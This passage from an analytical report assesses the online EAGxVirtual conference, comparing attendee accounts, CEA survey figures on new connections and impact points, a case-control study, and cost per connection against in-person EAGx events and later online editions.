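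Others changed their minds. Per Ivar Friborg had assumed that profit-seeking companies would develop alternative proteins quickly enough, but began to doubt this after the Good Food Institute's talk. Tristan Williams had dismissed mental health as a priority but reconsidered it as a career after meeting two coaches who argued that a therapist working specifically with members of the movement could do a lot of good. Williams still wanted to check the evidence. Chordia expected Giving Green's recommendations to influence 10–20% of a year's donations.

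Base's examples were about helping other people. The colleague advised an AI safety community builder, and Base met someone interested in building EA communities in the Middle East and North Africa and put them in touch with a contact. Both are promising first steps, but Base posted on the second day of the conference, too early to know whether they led to anything.

Baum found the geographic diversity "substantially better" than at the in-person EA Globals Baum could remember, which fits the organisers' count of 75 countries. Baum also praised online events for having lower emissions and costs, and for not requiring visas or long periods away from family. These advantages apply to any online conference.

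Williams's complaint about basic talks was the only real criticism. Williams also advised others to put office hours and one-on-ones first, and believed that many attendees had the same experience. The rest of the thread only partly supports this. Strahle was pleasantly surprised by the quality of the sessions, and talks prompted both applications to Charity Entrepreneurship and Friborg's change of mind.

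Earlier data on online events are also mixed. SEADS found that LTR was more closely tied to the community side than to the content at EAGxVirtual in June 2020, as it was at in-person events. At EA Global: Virtual, three months earlier, content had mattered more. SEADS suggested that the content there may have been unusually good, or the networking poor. The June organisers added an icebreaker session and more chat moderators. People may value an online conference for its meetings only when the organisers make it easy to meet.

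### Who posted, and when

Five of the seven attendees posted before the conference ended or within 15 minutes afterwards. Three of them and the organiser posted within 20 minutes of one another around midday on Sunday, perhaps because someone had just reminded them to. Only Morgan, who wrote ten days after the conference, and Williams, who wrote a month after, had much time to see whether their meetings led to anything.

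The thread asked for good news, so people who had a dull weekend had little reason to reply. Some attendees also had a reason to be seen replying. Chordia had learned at the conference that posting regularly on the EA Forum makes a person more visible, and Morgan had received similar advice about showing public evidence of involvement in EA. Both gave specific details, and having this incentive doesn't make their accounts untrue. The thread shows that such things happened to some people, but gives almost no indication of how often.

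There was no systematic follow-up either. Martin Hrádela planned to write a first forum post, about returning to EA after six years. Williams had just got into EAGxBerkeley, an in-person conference in December 2022, and hoped to compare the two. Neither reported back in the thread.

### CEA's follow-up survey

Base's July 2023 analysis of CEA-funded events is better evidence. In February and March 2023 he surveyed people who had attended events in the second half of 2022, including EAGxVirtual, and received about 500 responses across all events. He asked how many new connections they had made, and how many of those might speed up their "path to impact", for example by leading to a job or a collaboration. For the number of new connections, he averaged these answers with those given right after the event.

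He also asked attendees to describe what they had gained, and scored their answers himself:

- 50 points for starting a project in one of EA's cause areas
- 20 points for a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA-aligned organisation
- 10 points for shifting focus to one of EA's cause areas
- 5 points for meeting someone they intended to work with on a project
- 1 point for meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously

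He then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. The averages per attendee were:

| | EAGxVirtual 2022 | In-person EAGx |
|---|---|---|
| New connections | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Connections that might speed up their path to impact | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Impact points | 0.4 | 1.1 |

EAGxVirtual attendees reported a bit less than half as many connections as in-person attendees, and just over a third as many impact points. Chordia's 10 to 15 contacts were about three or four times the online average.

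The average could be 0.4 points even if most people gained nothing that Base could score. If one attendee in 50 got a job because of the conference and nobody else reported anything, the average would be exactly 0.4. Base found that the top three stories at each event accounted for 20–55% of the points. Most of the results in the progress thread would score low on this scale. Base gave no points to one respondent who had received "very interesting recommendations" about career plans, and Morgan's advice would probably also have received none unless it led to a job.

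The points are the weakest of the three measures. Base said he had not designed the system rigorously and might give different scores if he repeated the exercise. He trusted the number of new connections most, because attendees gave roughly the same answer when he asked again months later.

### In-person conferences and the limits of surveys

Other conferences in 2022 published their scores. The three EA Globals had an average LTR score of 9.02, according to CEA, which received about 1,200 survey responses. CEA wrote that these respondents reported more than 36,000 new connections, which would be about 30 each. The figure is more likely an estimate for all attendees, about 1,300 to 1,500 per event, or eight or nine connections each. EAGxBerkeley had roughly 550 to 600 attendees, 34% of whom answered its survey. It had an LTR score of 8.5 and an average of 8.1 new connections.

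EAGxVirtual's figure of 3.7 connections is less than half of either average. It is also lower than the figures for CEA's online conferences of March 2020 and March 2021, but higher than the 2.41 for the online side of EA Global London. The results of EAGxVirtual 2020 suggest that a low number of connections does not imply a low LTR score.

All these figures come from people judging an event they chose to attend and probably enjoyed. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, tried to avoid this problem at EAGxAustralia 2023, an in-person conference they had helped organise. They asked people about their recent behaviour and current attitudes before the conference and again six months later, without asking what the conference had done for them. They compared 38 attendees with 40 non-attendees, most of whom they had reached through mailing lists and Facebook groups.

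Across 20 numerical measures, they found only one significant difference in how the two groups changed, a fall in donations among the people who stayed away, and attributed it mainly to a few donors who give once a year. Another measure, very close to CEA's definition of a connection, was how many people in EA a respondent knew well enough to ask for a favour. Attendees' totals did not rise significantly more than the other group's. Some of the connections people report after a conference may fade, or may replace others that would have formed anyway.

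However, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. A commenter calculated that, with samples of this size, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the scales used for attitudes and behaviour. A reliable test would need about 200 people in each group. CEA's events team replied that it expects much of the value to come from a handful of attendees who find a new role or collaborator, and a survey of 38 attendees could easily miss them. Base's scores support this point, but the rarity of such outcomes also makes CEA's claim difficult to test. Nobody appears to have run a similar study on an online conference.

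### Costs

EAGxVirtual looks much better once we take costs into account. Base estimates that it cost $50 per registered person, or $80 per active one. The higher figure fits the survey averages better, since people who barely took part are unlikely to have filled in a survey. Dividing $80 by the average of 3.7 new connections gives about $22 per connection.

Base calculated that EAGx conferences generally cost about $880 per person, based on a total of $3.14 million and 3,568 attendees at five conferences. At 7.8 connections per person, each connection cost about $113, five times as much as one made online.

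The real gap may be wider, because the 3,568 attendees probably include those at EAGxVirtual. Base estimated that the EAGx conferences created 20,667 connections, after subtracting 16% for those that would have happened without CEA's support. If all 3,568 people had attended in person, the same method would give about 23,400. If 900 of them were online, it would give about 20,300, which is much closer to Base's estimate. In that case, the in-person conferences cost closer to $1,160 per person, and their average attendance was probably lower than the 714 calculated earlier.

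The online cost could be too low if it leaves out unpaid work. Base included organisers' time in his totals for EAGx conferences, but did not give a breakdown for EAGxVirtual. For the 2024 edition, EAGxVirtual (2024) advertised part-time paid roles that add up to between 1,350 and 1,600 hours. Suppose the 2022 team worked 1,500 hours that Base did not count, worth $20 an hour:

- Base's total for 2022: 900 × $50 = $45,000
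- Uncounted work: 1,500 × $20 = $30,000
- Cost per active attendee: $75,000 ÷ 560 ≈ $134
- Cost per new connection: $134 ÷ 3.7 ≈ $36

If the survey also overstated connections by a factor of two, each connection would cost about $72, still less than $113. These assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to the online event, and they ignore in-person attendees' travel costs.

The net cost of an in-person EAGx fell from about $845 per attendee in 2023 to about $580 in 2024, according to CEA (2024), and attendees made around nine new connections each. At the 2024 cost, that is about $64 per connection, roughly three times the 2022 online figure.

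Base called EAGxVirtual "far and away" the most cost-effective event his programme ran in the second half of 2022, but he did not plan to switch entirely to online events. This seems right, because someone who can attend either kind of conference will probably gain about twice as much in person, and the extra $800 is a small price if the conference leads them to a new career. The case for the online format is strongest for people who can't travel, since their alternative is usually no conference, and admitting more of them costs little.

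### Later editions

EA Anywhere hosted the next EAGxVirtual on 17–19 November 2023, with the near-open admission policy described above. More than 1,300 people had joined by that weekend, and the organisers later gave the total as over 1,400. AllisonA, Dion and colleagues (2024) recalled in *Updates for EAGxVirtual 2024* that a careers fair on the Friday was the best-attended event. The third edition in this run, on 15–17 November 2024, had over 1,000 attendees from 86 countries, including 27 who were the only person registered from their country. The organisers scheduled more than 100 sessions because they were no longer sure that one-on-ones were the best focus for an online audience with many newcomers. They also streamed the talks publicly, much as a commenter had suggested in June 2022.

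CEA took over in 2025 with EA Connect, held online on 5–7 December. In *Save the date EA Connect 2025* (2025), CEA described the format as very similar to EAGxVirtual's. Two weeks before the event, it had more than 3,000 registrations, and CEA (2025) expected over half to be newcomers. Only people CEA had previously accepted to an EA Global or EAGx could freely book one-on-ones, while newcomers could request 15-minute meetings with mentors, of whom there were about 120. CEA warned that there might not be enough mentors for everyone, and was considering separate events for the two groups in 2026. In February 2026, the EA Global website listed no upcoming online conference, though CEA may have added one later.
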